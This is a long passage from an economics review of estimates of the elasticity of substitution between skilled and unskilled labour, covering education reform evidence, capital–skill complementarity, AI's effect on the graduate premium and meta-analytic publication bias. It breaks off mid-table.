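India's District Primary Education Programme ran from 1994 to 2006 and paid for schools, teacher training and textbooks in 271 of about 600 districts. Districts were more likely to receive money if their female literacy rate in 1991 was below the national average of 39.29 per cent. In *Large-Scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium*, Khanna (2023) compared districts just below this cutoff with districts just above it, which should otherwise have been similar. The wage data come from 2009–10, about 15 years after the programme began.

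In districts just below the cutoff, workers under 35 had 0.72 more years of schooling and earned 11 log points more. Khanna estimated that the programme raised the share of skilled workers, defined as those who had finished upper primary school, by 17 percentage points. The larger supply reduced the return to a year of schooling from 19.9 to 13.4 per cent. These figures imply a σ of 4.24 if firms did not respond by adopting equipment that favours skilled workers. Khanna finds that they did to some extent, so 4.24 includes part of technology's response and is closer to a long-run elasticity.

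This estimate did not hold up well. Roodman (2023), in a comment also titled *Large-Scale Education Reform in General Equilibrium*, rebuilt the data and found that four districts just above the cutoff were missing. Three of them had received the programme's money anyway. Restoring all four reduced the estimated effect on schooling by more than half. In a November 2025 revision, Roodman puts the reduction at two-thirds and reports that, with other corrections, the effects on schooling and wages are within one standard error of zero.

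In *Response to “Comment on Khanna (2023)”* (2023), Khanna argues that frequent changes to district boundaries introduce errors at the cutoff, where the method gives districts the most weight. With the four districts included, the effect on schooling is 0.30 years and statistically insignificant in the original range of literacy rates, but 0.37 to 0.57 years and significant in wider ranges.

Even if the programme did increase schooling, the data provide little information about σ. The calculation divides a change in supply by a change in relative wages, and when both are uncertain the estimate can be almost anything. With all of Roodman's 2023 changes, the estimate of σ is 0.02, with a standard error of about 121,000.

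### Why rich countries' graduates still earn a premium

Educated workers are far more plentiful in rich countries than in poor ones, but an extra year of schooling raises pay by nearly as much in rich countries. Suppose the relative supply of skilled workers is ten times as high in a rich country as in a poor one, and the premium is the same in both. The premium equation then requires AS/AU to be 100 times as high in the rich country if σ is 1.5, but only 2.2 times as high if σ is 4. AS/AU includes both technology and the quality of the workers, so we cannot tell from wages and supplies alone whether rich countries have better-trained graduates, technology that favours graduates, or a high σ.

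In 2006, Francesco Caselli and John Coleman kept σ at its conventional short-run value and attributed the difference to technology. In their model, firms choose among methods that trade off the productivity of skilled workers against that of unskilled workers, and firms with access to many graduates choose methods that favour graduates. In 2014, Benjamin Jones also considered low values of σ but attributed the difference to better schooling. Caselli and Antonio Ciccone replied that the same data fit either explanation.

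Data on migrants can distinguish the two explanations, because migrants bring their skills to a new country but not their home country's technology. Suppose again that both countries pay the same premium. If technology explains why, wages rise by the same percentage for graduates and non-graduates who move from the poor country to the rich one. If better training explains it, wages rise much less for the graduates who move than for the non-graduates, because those graduates lack the training of graduates in the rich country.

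*Skilled Labor Productivity and Cross-Country Income Differences* (Hendricks and Schoellman, 2023) uses this method to compare the United States with poor countries. Skilled migrants gain only modestly less from migrating than unskilled ones, so differences in technology explain most of the gap in AS/AU. Federico Rossi also uses US immigrants' earnings to measure worker quality and reaches a similar conclusion, keeping σ low and treating the technology gap as a separate fact about rich countries.

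Hendricks and Schoellman show that this gap can instead be part of σ. They prove that a model in which firms choose from a common frontier gives the same results as one with fixed technology and a higher σ. In the notation that Bils and colleagues use for the same result, the long-run elasticity is

long-run σ = (ωσ − σ + 1)/(ω − σ + 1)

where a smaller ω means that firms' choice of technology responds more strongly to supply. If σ is 1.5 and ω is 1, the long-run elasticity is 2, as in Acemoglu's basic model. If ω is 0.6, it is 4. The model requires ω to be greater than σ − 1, which keeps the long-run elasticity finite, so unlike in Acemoglu's model, more graduates always lower the premium at least slightly.

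If every country has the same frontier, only differences in worker quality remain to be explained. In the example with ten times the relative supply, the long-run σ is 2 if the rich country's graduates, relative to its non-graduates, are ten times as productive as the poor country's, and 4.3 if they are only twice as productive. Migrants' wages suggest that the quality gap is small, which is why the method produces high values. Hendricks and Schoellman cite estimates of 4 to 6. These values will be too high if rich countries use skill-biased technology for reasons unrelated to their supply of graduates, such as the industries they specialise in.

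### A lower bound from fifty years of growth

Bils and colleagues obtained their estimate from changes over time. Between 1960 and 2010, schooling rose rapidly around the world, but the return to a year of schooling did not fall. If the relative supply of skilled labour triples while the skill premium stays constant, AS/AU must rise ninefold at a σ of 1.5, but by only 44 per cent at a σ of 4. A ninefold rise would have made output grow much faster than it did, unless technology for less educated workers had deteriorated.

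Bils and colleagues calculated for 60 countries that the technology available to workers without secondary schooling must have got worse unless σ is nearly 4 or higher. At a σ of 1.5, it would have had to lose 98 per cent of its productivity. Firms shifting their efforts towards more educated workers cannot explain such a loss, because the calculation already allows for that shift.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar conflict in American data, kept σ low and concluded that machines had taken over workers' tasks. The same explanation could weaken the lower bound of 4. If machines took over work from people with little schooling, their measured productivity could have fallen without any technology getting worse. The bound therefore holds only if automation played a small role in the growth of the 60 countries.

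The upper bound on σ is about 6. Test scores and immigrants' earnings indicate that schools are better in rich countries, which should raise the return to schooling there. If σ were very high, the abundance of graduates would do little to offset this, and returns in rich countries would be higher than they are. A σ well above 6 would fit the data only if the technology available in rich countries favoured *less* educated workers, which Bils and colleagues consider implausible.

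Some studies of long periods find lower values. Ciccone and Peri's estimate of 1.5 for American states uses censuses taken ten years apart. But their year effects remove the effect of any technology that spread to all states at once, so the estimate leaves out much of the response that a national long-run elasticity should include. Bils and colleagues cite Hannes Malmberg's study of international trade, which also implies a low σ and which they regard as a fairly long-run estimate. They also cite a higher elasticity, 4 to 5, that Bowlus and coauthors found for the United States after adjusting for changes in workers' skills.

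### Developing countries

In many developing countries, regressions of the skill premium on relative supply give a coefficient that is near zero or even positive. Economists usually interpret this coefficient as −1/σ, which would make σ very large or negative. Behar argues that over long periods the coefficient is σ − 2, as in the directed-technology model, so a coefficient of zero means that σ is 2.

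Behar estimates a σ of 2 or slightly more from a worldwide panel of countries. The estimate for Latin America is also about 2, or 1.7 to 1.8 when the regression allows for gradual adjustment. Pooled estimates from earlier studies are also lower for developing countries than for the world as a whole. Behar's estimates are short-run elasticities inferred from long-run data. In Behar's model, a σ of 1.7 to 1.8 corresponds to a long-run elasticity of 3.3 to 5, which is close to the range that Bils and colleagues found, so the two papers agree more than their headline estimates suggest.

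Behar's formula also makes estimates look more precise than they are. A coefficient of −0.37 implies a σ of 2.7 on the usual interpretation and 1.63 on Behar's, while a coefficient of −0.05 implies 20 or 1.95. Behar counts this low sensitivity as an advantage, because errors in measuring supply push the coefficient towards zero and so change σ only a little. But pure noise would also give a σ of 2. An estimate of 2 is therefore weak evidence unless other evidence, such as direct data on the machines that firms adopt, shows that technology responded to supply.

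### Forecasts of two years and of thirty

For a two-year forecast, a σ of about 1.5 is reasonable, though the Norwegian estimate of 1.07 suggests it could be lower. Wages may also respond slowly for other reasons. Carneiro and colleagues estimate that in Norway, where unions and employers negotiated pay centrally, only about a quarter of the change in graduates' relative productivity showed up in their relative pay.

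For a thirty-year forecast, an elasticity of about 4 is a better choice, with a plausible range from 2 to 6. Acemoglu's basic model implies the low end when the short-run σ is 1.5. With a long-run elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates would lower their relative pay by about 6 per cent in the first two years but leave it only 2.4 per cent lower after thirty. Much of the recovery could come early, since the Norwegian firms seem to have changed their methods within a few years. But those firms could adopt existing technology, and inventing new technology takes longer.

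A forecaster who uses a σ of 4 should not also assume that relative demand will keep growing at its past rate, because some of that growth was a response to supply. In Katz and Murphy's regression, the trend added 3.3 log points a year to the premium while relative supply grew by 4.5 per cent a year. If the short-run σ was 1.41, the long-run σ was 4 and technology kept pace with supply, about 2.1 of those 3.3 points were a response to the growth in graduates. Demand growth should then slow some years after supply growth does. This could explain part of the slowdown in demand growth after 1992, which followed a decade of slower growth in the number of graduates.

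Task displacement raises the premium less when σ is higher, so the effect of a single round of automation should shrink over the decades as σ rises, provided that firms find new ways to use displaced workers. But if machines take over more work every year, firms will not yet have adapted to the latest round, and the premium will stay higher than a σ of 4 implies.

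## Models in which machines complement skilled workers

The canonical model leaves out equipment, so its technology trend includes any effect that cheaper computers or machine tools have on relative demand. In 1969 the economist Zvi Griliches proposed that equipment substitutes less easily for skilled than for unskilled labour, a property called capital–skill complementarity. A computer-controlled lathe, for instance, can replace several machine operators, but someone still has to program it. If Griliches was right, firms that buy more equipment because its price has fallen will want more skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. The skill premium can then rise even as graduates become more plentiful, and economists can explain the rise with data on equipment instead of an unobserved trend.

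### Equipment as a third input

Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, built this idea into a model of the US economy. Besides skilled labour (S) and unskilled labour (U), their production function includes equipment (K) and buildings (B). It first combines equipment and skilled labour into a joint input, X, and then combines X with unskilled labour. With the letters changed, it is

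X = [b·K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−b)·(AS·S)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Y = A·B^α·[a·(AU·U)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X^((σ−1)/σ)]^((1−α)·σ/(σ−1))

ε is the elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour, and σ is the elasticity between unskilled labour and X. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to owners of buildings, a and b are weights, and A is technology that makes all inputs more productive. Krusell and colleagues estimated σ at 1.67 and ε at 0.67 from US data for 1963–1992. Equipment therefore replaces unskilled workers fairly easily but is a gross complement to skilled ones.

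The growth of the skill premium in this model is

−(1/σ)·(gS − gU) + ((σ−1)/σ)·(gAS − gAU) + (1/ε − 1/σ)·κ·(gK − gS − gAS)

where each g is a growth rate and κ is equipment's share of the joint income of equipment and skilled workers. The model thus splits premium growth into a relative quantity effect, a relative efficiency effect and a capital–skill effect, in that order. The quantity and efficiency effects are the canonical model's premium equation in growth rates. The capital–skill effect is new. It raises the premium when σ is above ε and equipment grows faster than skilled labour, and it disappears when σ and ε are equal.

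### A fall in equipment prices

This example uses the economy with 50 graduates and 100 non-graduates, where each graduate earns 1.80 times as much as a non-graduate, and ignores buildings. Of every $100 of income, $22 goes to the owners of equipment, $37 to graduates and $41 to non-graduates, so κ is 22/59, or 0.37. The number of workers stays fixed, and equipment becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the unskilled wage.

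With Krusell and colleagues' elasticities, firms respond by using about 9.5 per cent more equipment. Each 1 per cent increase in equipment raises the premium by (1/0.67 − 1/1.67)·0.37, or 0.33 per cent. The premium therefore rises by about 3 per cent, taking the wage ratio from 1.80 to about 1.85. The table compares this with two other values of ε, keeping σ at 1.67.

| ε | Skill premium | Graduates' real wage | Non-graduates' real wage |
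|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | +3.1% | +4.3% | +1.2% |
| 1.67 | none | +2.3% | +2.3% |
| 2.5 | −1.6% | +1.3% | +3.0% |

When equipment replaces graduates more easily than it replaces non-graduates, as in the bottom row, cheaper equipment narrows the premium.

Non-graduates gain in every row. *Capital-skill complementarity in firms and in the aggregate economy* (Berlingieri, Boeri and colleagues, 2024) shows that this follows from the form of the function, whatever values the elasticities take. In this model, therefore, cheaper equipment cannot explain why the real wages of less educated American men fell in the 1980s.

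### Several elasticities for the same two inputs

With only two inputs, employers can respond to a change in relative wages in just one way, by using more of one input and less of the other. With three, the answer to "how easily does equipment replace unskilled labour?" depends on what happens to skilled labour in the meantime. Economists use several definitions:

- The parameters σ and ε describe substitution at each stage of the function, with other inputs held constant.
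- The Allen–Uzawa elasticity is the percentage change in the use of one input when the price of another rises by 1 per cent, divided by the second input's share of costs. Output stays constant, but firms can adjust every input.
- The Morishima elasticity is the percentage change in the *ratio* of two inputs when the price of one of them changes by 1 per cent. It can differ according to which price changes.

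In the example economy, the same production function gives these values:

| Definition | Equipment and unskilled labour | Equipment and skilled labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the function | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Allen–Uzawa | 1.67 | −0.02 | 1.69 |
| Morishima (equipment price changes) | 1.04 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Capital–skill complementarity holds under all three definitions, but the gap between the two elasticities is more than four times as large under one definition as under another. Two studies can therefore report very different elasticities even if they describe firms' behaviour in the same way.

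The effect of education on the premium also depends on what changes the relative supply of graduates and whether firms can adjust their equipment. Suppose the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 per cent while the stock of equipment stays fixed. If the rise comes entirely from non-graduates leaving the workforce, the premium falls by 5.5 per cent. If it comes from extra graduates, the premium falls by 8.5 per cent, because more graduates now share the same equipment. If firms can instead buy equipment at an unchanged price relative to the unskilled wage, the premium falls by 7.1 per cent in both cases. An economist using the canonical model would infer a σ of 1.67, 1.07 or 1.30 respectively. Katz and Murphy's 1.41 and Krusell and colleagues' 1.67 are therefore estimates of different quantities, even though both describe how easily skilled and unskilled labour replace each other.

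The model combines inputs in stages, which economists call nesting. Because unskilled labour combines with X as a whole, its elasticity of substitution with equipment has to equal its elasticity with skilled labour. The figure of 1.67 therefore applies both to replacing non-graduates with machines and to replacing them with graduates, although in principle the two elasticities could differ. Krusell and colleagues also considered nesting the two kinds of labour together, which would force equipment to replace both equally easily, but this did not fit the data.

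Berlingieri and colleagues prefer a function that gives each input its own substitution parameter, so no two elasticities have to be equal. With this function, cheaper equipment can also lower the unskilled wage if complementarity is strong enough. In the example economy, this would happen only if the Allen–Uzawa elasticity between equipment and unskilled labour exceeded about 3.5, more than twice the estimated value, while the other two elasticities stayed the same.

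### What the estimates depend on

Krusell and colleagues chose the parameters that best matched labour's share of income and the ratio of the skilled to the unskilled wage bill, while requiring equipment and buildings to earn the same expected return. They then compared the model's skill premium with the actual one and found that measured inputs could account for most of the changes in the actual premium. This fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the wage-bill ratio is the premium multiplied by relative hours. The hours come from the data, so a model that matches the wage-bill ratio will also match the premium.

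The original estimate of σ is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.95 to about 7, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for ε. The whole interval for σ lies above that for ε, so the model still implies complementarity, but how strong it is remains uncertain. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, repeated the estimation on the original data and obtained nearly the same σ with a standard error about a fifteenth as large, which would narrow the interval to between 1.6 and 1.8.

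Neither standard error reflects uncertainty about the main assumption, which is that AS and AU have no trend. Under that assumption, equipment has to explain the whole long-run increase in relative demand. But the stock of equipment has grown fairly steadily, much like the linear time trend in Katz and Murphy's regression. If better management methods or growing trade had also raised the demand for graduates year after year, the estimation would attribute their effect to equipment and overstate complementarity. Berlingieri and colleagues regard this as the central objection to estimates from national data.

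The results also depend on how statisticians measure equipment prices, because they divide spending on equipment by a price index to get a quantity. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, a quality-adjusted index shows the price halving, so the new computer counts as two old ones. The official US figures miss some of these improvements, so researchers in this field use adjusted indexes. Ohanian and colleagues use an index in which the price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by 4.3 per cent a year between 1963 and 1992 and by 6.6 per cent a year afterwards. By 2019 the stock of equipment was more than 80 times its 1963 level, while the stock of buildings was less than five times its 1963 level.

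A rough calculation shows how sensitive the model's prediction is to the measurement of equipment quality. In the data for 1963–2017 in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (Maliar, Maliar and Tsener, 2020), equipment grew by about 8.1 per cent a year, the number of skilled workers by 3.7 per cent and the number of unskilled workers by 0.8 per cent. If κ was one half (higher than in the example economy because graduates were scarcer for most of the period), the original elasticities imply that the quantity effect lowered the premium by about 1.8 per cent a year and the capital–skill effect raised it by about 2.0 per cent. The model therefore predicts that the premium grew by 0.2 per cent a year, compared with actual growth of 0.6 per cent. Because the prediction is a small difference between two large effects, a small measurement error can change its sign. If the index overstated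 quality improvements by one percentage point a year, the capital–skill effect would shrink to 1.5 per cent and the model would predict a falling premium.

Researchers who switch to another index would also re-estimate the elasticities, which would offset part of this error. Ohanian and colleagues report that Linnea Polgreen and Pedro Silos did this in 2008 and found complementarity with every price series they tried. The choice of index therefore casts more doubt on how strong the complementarity is than on whether it exists.

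### Has complementarity weakened?

Two teams re-estimated the model with about 25 more years of data. The last column of the table gives 1/ε − 1/σ, which determines how much the premium rises with additional equipment for a given κ.

| Study | Years | σ | ε | 1/ε − 1/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and colleagues | 1963–1992 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Maliar and colleagues | 1963–1992 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
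| Maliar and colleagues | 1963–2017 | 1.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ohanian and colleagues | 1963–1992 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Ohanian and colleagues | 1963–2019 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In both studies, adding the later years lowers the estimate of complementarity by about a fifth. The decline after 1992 was probably larger, since the longer samples still include the earlier period. Castex, Cho and Dechter (2022) also conclude in *The Decline in Capital-Skill Complementarity* that complementarity has weakened.

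The evidence for this decline in complementarity comes largely from labour's share of income and only indirectly from graduates' pay. When equipment strongly complements skilled labour, rapid growth in equipment makes skilled workers so productive that labour's share should rise. With the original elasticities, Ohanian and colleagues' model predicts that labour's share would have risen from an average of 69 per cent to 78 per cent by 2019, but it fell. A higher ε reduces this error, which is why the estimated value is higher. But economists have also attributed the fall in labour's share to offshoring, greater concentration within industries and faster depreciation of equipment, and any of these could make complementarity appear to weaken when it had not. Subtracting depreciation from income gives somewhat stronger complementarity in both periods and still shows a decline of about a fifth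 between them, but this does not settle whether complementarity weakened.

Ohanian and colleagues suggest that artificial intelligence and machine learning may have started to replace skilled work. They can't test this with their data, which treat all equipment, including software, as a single input.

The model has forecast the premium much better than the canonical model. Maliar and colleagues combined the elasticities estimated for 1963–1992 with the actual quantities of equipment and labour in later years, and their predictions stayed close to the actual premium up to 2017. In a similar test, Ohanian and colleagues' model predicted the rise up to the early 2000s and the slower growth that followed, but missed a later acceleration.

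However, the premium in these studies kept rising after 2000, while the one that Bengali and colleagues measured stalled. Maliar and colleagues compare people with at least a college degree (including postgraduates) plus half of those with some college to everyone else. Bengali and colleagues compare college graduates to high-school graduates. Growing numbers of well-paid postgraduates could therefore raise the first premium but not the second, and a model that correctly predicts the first may still fail to explain why the second stalled.

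Baksy (2024) argues in *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand* that the standard account fails to explain why the premium stalled, since equipment prices kept falling after 2000 and the premium should have kept rising. Baksy's explanation is that graduates had become so expensive that firms adopted technologies that need fewer of them.

In Krusell and colleagues' model, graduates are permanently better at using equipment such as computers. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), in *New Technologies and the College Premium*, instead assume that this advantage fades as technologies age. They estimate from the text of patents and job advertisements that new technologies arrived faster from the 1970s until a slowdown in the 2000s, and that these changes in pace account for a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates since 1980.

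The two models lead to different forecasts. Maliar and colleagues expect the skill premium to keep rising until 2037, though more slowly, because they assume that equipment will keep growing as it has in the past. Hassan and colleagues expect the premium to return halfway to its long-run level by 2080 if the pace of invention does not change again.

### Evidence from firms and industries

Berlingieri and colleagues avoided the problem of the national trend by using data on French firms. Firms import equipment from different countries by different means of transport, so a rise in the price of oil or jet fuel raises the price of equipment more for some firms than for others. This variation has little to do with each firm's demand for graduates. They estimated how firms changed their mix of inputs in response, and then calculated what those responses implied for France as a whole.

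The analysis has to extend from firms to the whole economy because machines and skilled workers can be complements in the economy even if they are not complements within any single firm. When equipment becomes cheaper, firms that use a lot of it can cut their prices and expand. If those firms also employ many graduates, the demand for graduates rises across the economy.

A study of France found that a 1 per cent fall in the price of equipment raises the skill premium by only 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.29 per cent in the example economy. If equipment prices fell by 6.6 per cent a year relative to unskilled wages, the premium would rise by about 0.4 per cent a year on the French estimate and by 1.9 per cent in the example. The use of French data does not explain the gap, because Krusell and colleagues' method gives similar results for France and the United States. The choice of production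 function does not explain it either.

Between 1997 and 2007, the growing supply of French graduates pushed the skill premium down, and cheaper equipment offset only part of this. The premium still rose slightly, so other skill-biased technical change must have made up the difference. Explaining the premium therefore still requires the unobserved trend that Krusell and colleagues had hoped to do without. Ten years of data may be too short to capture the gradual reorganisation of work around new machines, so the long-run effect of equipment could be larger than 0.06. But this study has the best evidence on cause and effect, and it suggests that the national estimates greatly exaggerate the effect of equipment.

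Complementarity also varies between industries. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, fitted Krusell and colleagues' model separately to 53 US industries for 1988–2018 and found complementarity in 44 of them. The estimates of σ range from 0.2 to infinity and those of ε from 0.3 to infinity. Some of this spread must be noise, since each estimate uses only about 30 years of data. But Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2022), in *Occupational exposure to capital-embodied technical change*, also find large differences between occupations in how easily equipment replaces workers. They conclude that which workers are exposed to new technology depends more on these differences than on differences in how fast equipment improves.

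Equipment has not always favoured skilled workers. In *People and Machines*, Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) studied US manufacturing from 1860 to 1930. They used immigration to identify changes in each county's mix of literate and illiterate workers. Before about 1890, capital complemented both groups, but the less skilled more. After that, the complementarity shifted towards skilled workers.

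### Software, robots and AI

Computers account for much of the measured growth in equipment, and studies that separate them from other machines also find that they complement skilled workers. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020) uses data on industries in several OECD countries and concludes that information and communication equipment complements skilled workers more than unskilled ones, and women more than men. Battisti, Del Gatto and colleagues find that robots, too, replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones.

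The most recent estimates also include intangible capital, such as software, research and investment in how a firm is organised. *Working in an Immaterial World* (O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi, 2026) covers the United States, Britain and six other European countries from 1995 to 2019. Both computer equipment and intangible capital were associated with a higher graduate premium. But the premium fell in most of these countries, mainly because the number of graduates grew quickly.

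O'Mahony and colleagues also used shares of AI patents to separate industries that create AI from those that only use it. The link between technology and the premium was stronger in the AI-creating industries, and it strengthened after 2005. Research and design were associated with a higher premium in these industries, while investment in organisation mattered more in AI-using ones.

These results concern an earlier generation of AI. The data end three years before ChatGPT was released, and the study does not measure AI capital separately. The graduates who build a technology may also fare differently from those whose work it can do. If generative AI replaces graduates more easily than non-graduates, its ε will be higher than its σ, and cheaper AI will narrow the premium, as in the bottom row of the table on equipment prices.

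## What meta-analysis of the published estimates finds

A meta-analysis averages the estimates that other researchers have reported and checks for signs of bias in that average. Tomas Havranek, Zuzana Irsova, Lubica Laslopova and Olesia Zeynalova produced the first one for σ, and successive versions of it reached opposite conclusions. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor* (2020) put σ for the United States between 0.6 and 0.9, as did a working paper of January 2021. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), reports a mean σ of 4 with a lower bound of 2. It supersedes both the earlier range and the conclusion they drew from it, that skill-biased technical change narrows the skill premium.

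The reversal happened because the working papers corrected σ for bias, while the published version corrected 1/σ, which is what most studies estimate.

### The dataset

For the working paper, Havranek and colleagues went through the first 500 results of a Google Scholar search, the reference lists of the relevant studies and three older surveys. They stopped searching in March 2019, with 729 estimates from 76 studies dating from 1970 to 2018.

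The raw estimates run from −437 to 1,000. The extreme values come from inverting coefficients close to zero, so that 0.001 becomes 1,000. Havranek and colleagues replaced estimates below −0.34 or above 8.81 with those cut-offs. The mean was then 1.93 and the median 1.41, which is also Katz and Murphy's estimate. About 64.6 per cent of the estimates are above 1 and 29.6 per cent are between 0 and 1. Only 34.7 per cent are between 1 and 2, the range from which economists usually choose a value for their models.

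About half of the estimates compare occupations, typically white-collar with blue-collar workers, instead of levels of education. Some studies report dozens of estimates and others only one or two, so giving every study the same weight changes the averages a great deal.

| Group | Estimates | Mean σ | Mean σ with equal weight per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled means college | 199 | 2.91 | 2.35 |
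| Skilled means high school | 172 | 2.18 | 3.23 |
| Skilled means type of occupation | 358 | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Manufacturing | 275 | 1.15 | 2.34 |
| Other sectors | 454 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| σ estimated directly | 340 | 1.10 | 1.99 |
| 1/σ estimated, then inverted | 389 | 2.65 | 2.55 |
| All | 729 | 1.93 | 2.36 |

σ does not differ between manufacturing and other sectors when each study gets equal weight. Without that weighting, σ appears much lower in manufacturing because a few studies contribute many low estimates for that sector.

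### Measurement error

Errors in measuring the relative supply of skilled workers push its estimated coefficient towards zero (attenuation bias). If σ is 2, the true coefficient in a regression of the skill premium on relative supply is −0.5. If errors make up a fifth of the variance of measured supply, the estimated coefficient shrinks by a fifth to −0.4, which implies a σ of 2.5. If they make up half the variance, the implied σ is 4.

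Some researchers instead regress relative employment on relative wages, which gives σ directly. Errors in measuring wages then bias the estimate of σ towards zero. If error accounts for a fifth of the variance in measured relative wages, a true σ of 2 would be estimated as 1.6. If measurement error were the only problem, the true value would lie between the direct and the inverted estimates.

Havranek and colleagues used this idea to estimate the size of the bias. Inverted estimates average 2.65 and direct ones 1.10, and the gap remained about as large when they controlled for other differences between the studies. They attributed the gap to attenuation bias and corrected for it by taking the midpoint. They call this correction crude because a precise one would require the original data from all 76 studies.

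But the gap would exist even with perfect data. When a researcher runs a simple regression in both directions on the same data, the direct estimate always equals the inverted one multiplied by R², the share of variation explained. Anything that lowers R² therefore widens the gap, including changes in demand. Suppose σ is 2, there is no measurement error, and past enrolment fixes the supply of graduates. If supply explains 40 per cent of the variation in the premium and unrelated shifts in demand explain the rest, the inverted estimate is 2, which is correct, and the direct estimate is 0.8. Averaging the two would give 1.4, which is too low.

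The inverted estimate is therefore usually more sensible for a whole country, where the number of graduates changes slowly. The direct estimate suits a single firm better, because a firm has to accept market wages and chooses how many people to hire.

The same gap appears in research on how many workers a firm gains by raising pay. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that inverted estimates were larger than direct ones. The gap was smaller among studies with a strategy for separating cause from effect. This suggests that part of the gap comes from failing to separate the two, a problem that better measurement of wages or employment would not fix.

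### Selective publication

Researchers are less likely to report a result that is statistically insignificant or has the wrong sign. They may take it as evidence of a mistake and try other specifications until the result looks reasonable. Each decision can be defensible, but together they bias the literature.

Havranek and colleagues found clear signs of selective reporting in the t-statistics, which are the estimates divided by their standard errors. A result usually counts as significant when its t-statistic exceeds 1.96. Of the t-statistics close to that threshold, 59 per cent were above it, and of those close to zero, 65 per cent were positive. Without selective reporting, both shares should be about half.

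This test shows that selection occurs, but not whether it makes the average σ too high or too low. The direction depends on whether researchers estimated σ or 1/σ. Insignificant estimates of σ are usually small, so leaving them out raises the average. Insignificant estimates of 1/σ are also usually small, but they imply a large σ, so leaving them out lowers the average. For example, a researcher who discards an estimate of 1/σ of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1, removes a σ of 10 from the literature.

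The table compares two imaginary literatures in which researchers publish only positive and significant results.

| Researchers estimate | True σ | Standard error of each estimate | Smallest publishable estimate | Average published estimate | σ that readers infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/σ | 4 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| σ | 1 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.60 | 1.6 |

In both literatures, the elasticity σ appears to be 1.6, close to the conventional value, but its true value is 4 in one and 1 in the other.

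### Averaging before or after inversion

Even without selection, the result also depends on whether a reviewer averages the estimates before or after inverting them. Suppose three studies estimate 1/σ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5, which gives a σ of 2. Inverting each estimate first gives σ values of 10, 2 and 1.1, which average about 4.4. The first study dominates this second average because inversion magnifies differences between small numbers.

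Inversion also exaggerates the difference between estimates on either side of zero. Coefficients of 0.05 and −0.05 are nearly the same result, and modest noise could turn one into the other, but they invert to a σ of 20 and a σ of −20. The working paper's cut-offs change these to 8.81 and −0.34, so the second study enters the average as if it had found almost no substitution, although its data suggest that supply hardly affects wages.

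Averaging 1/σ avoids both problems, but it does not explain why the published σ is higher. In the example with three studies, averaging before inverting *lowers* σ, so the rise to 4 must come from the correction for selective publication.

### How the conclusion reversed

Most corrections for publication bias compare precise estimates with imprecise ones. The size of an estimate should be unrelated to its standard error if researchers report everything, but if they report only significant results, imprecise studies get published only when their estimates are large. A reviewer can correct for this by regressing the estimates on their standard errors and taking the predicted value at a standard error of zero.

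In the working paper, Havranek and colleagues applied this method to the 638 values of σ that had standard errors. The simplest version reduced the mean to about 1.4. Three newer methods, which do not assume that the bias grows linearly with the standard error, gave 0.83, 0.95 and 1.02.

They then used Bayesian model averaging, which combines many regressions with different sets of explanatory variables, to predict what a well-designed American study would find. The prediction based on their own view of good practice was 0.86. Those based on the methods of two prominent articles, by Autor and by Card, were 0.68 and 0.64. The range from 0.6 to 0.9 comes from these three predictions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first ran from 0.3 to 1.42, so the working paper's own results did not rule out a σ above 1.

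All three predictions also use the midpoint between direct and inverted estimates. The two differ by 1.55 in the model, so treating the inverted estimates as correct would add half of that, or 0.78, to each prediction. The range for the United States would then be 1.4 to 1.6, the conventional value. Treating the direct estimates as correct would instead give a σ between −0.14 and 0.09, which is hardly credible because employers do replace one kind of worker with the other. The headline claim that σ is below 1 therefore depended on choosing the midpoint, which the data could not justify.

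For the published version, Havranek and colleagues corrected 1/σ instead. In that analysis, selective publication exaggerates the reported 1/σ and so makes σ look too low, while measurement error still makes σ look too high. The two biases partly cancel, but publication bias is larger.

Behar gives the intermediate steps from the version that appeared online in 2022. Correcting for publication bias raised the mean σ to 10, so 1/σ fell to 0.1. Correcting for bias in the estimation methods then lowered σ to 3.7. Zeynalova (2023), one of the four researchers, describes the same sequence in her doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays on the Economics of Education*, where the inverse is close to zero after the correction for publication bias and σ is 4 after both corrections.

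| | Working paper, 2021 | Revised version, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity corrected | σ | 1/σ |
| Selective publication makes σ look | too high | too low |
| Measurement error makes σ look | too high | too high |
| Mean σ after correcting for publication bias | about 1 | 10 |
| σ after both corrections | 0.6–0.9 (United States) | about 4 (all countries) |
| σ in developing countries | 0.2–0.5 | 2.1 |

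### Which correction is better justified

For studies that estimate 1/σ, correcting that estimate for selective reporting is clearly better than correcting the σ derived from it. Researchers see the coefficient and its significance before they invert it, so it is the number they are most likely to use when deciding whether to report a result.

There is also a mathematical reason. The usual approximation for the standard error of an inverted estimate is σ² multiplied by the standard error of 1/σ. A large σ therefore gets a large standard error automatically. Suppose three equally precise studies estimate 1/σ at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.1, and all three are published in full:

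| Estimated 1/σ | Standard error of 1/σ | σ | Standard error of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
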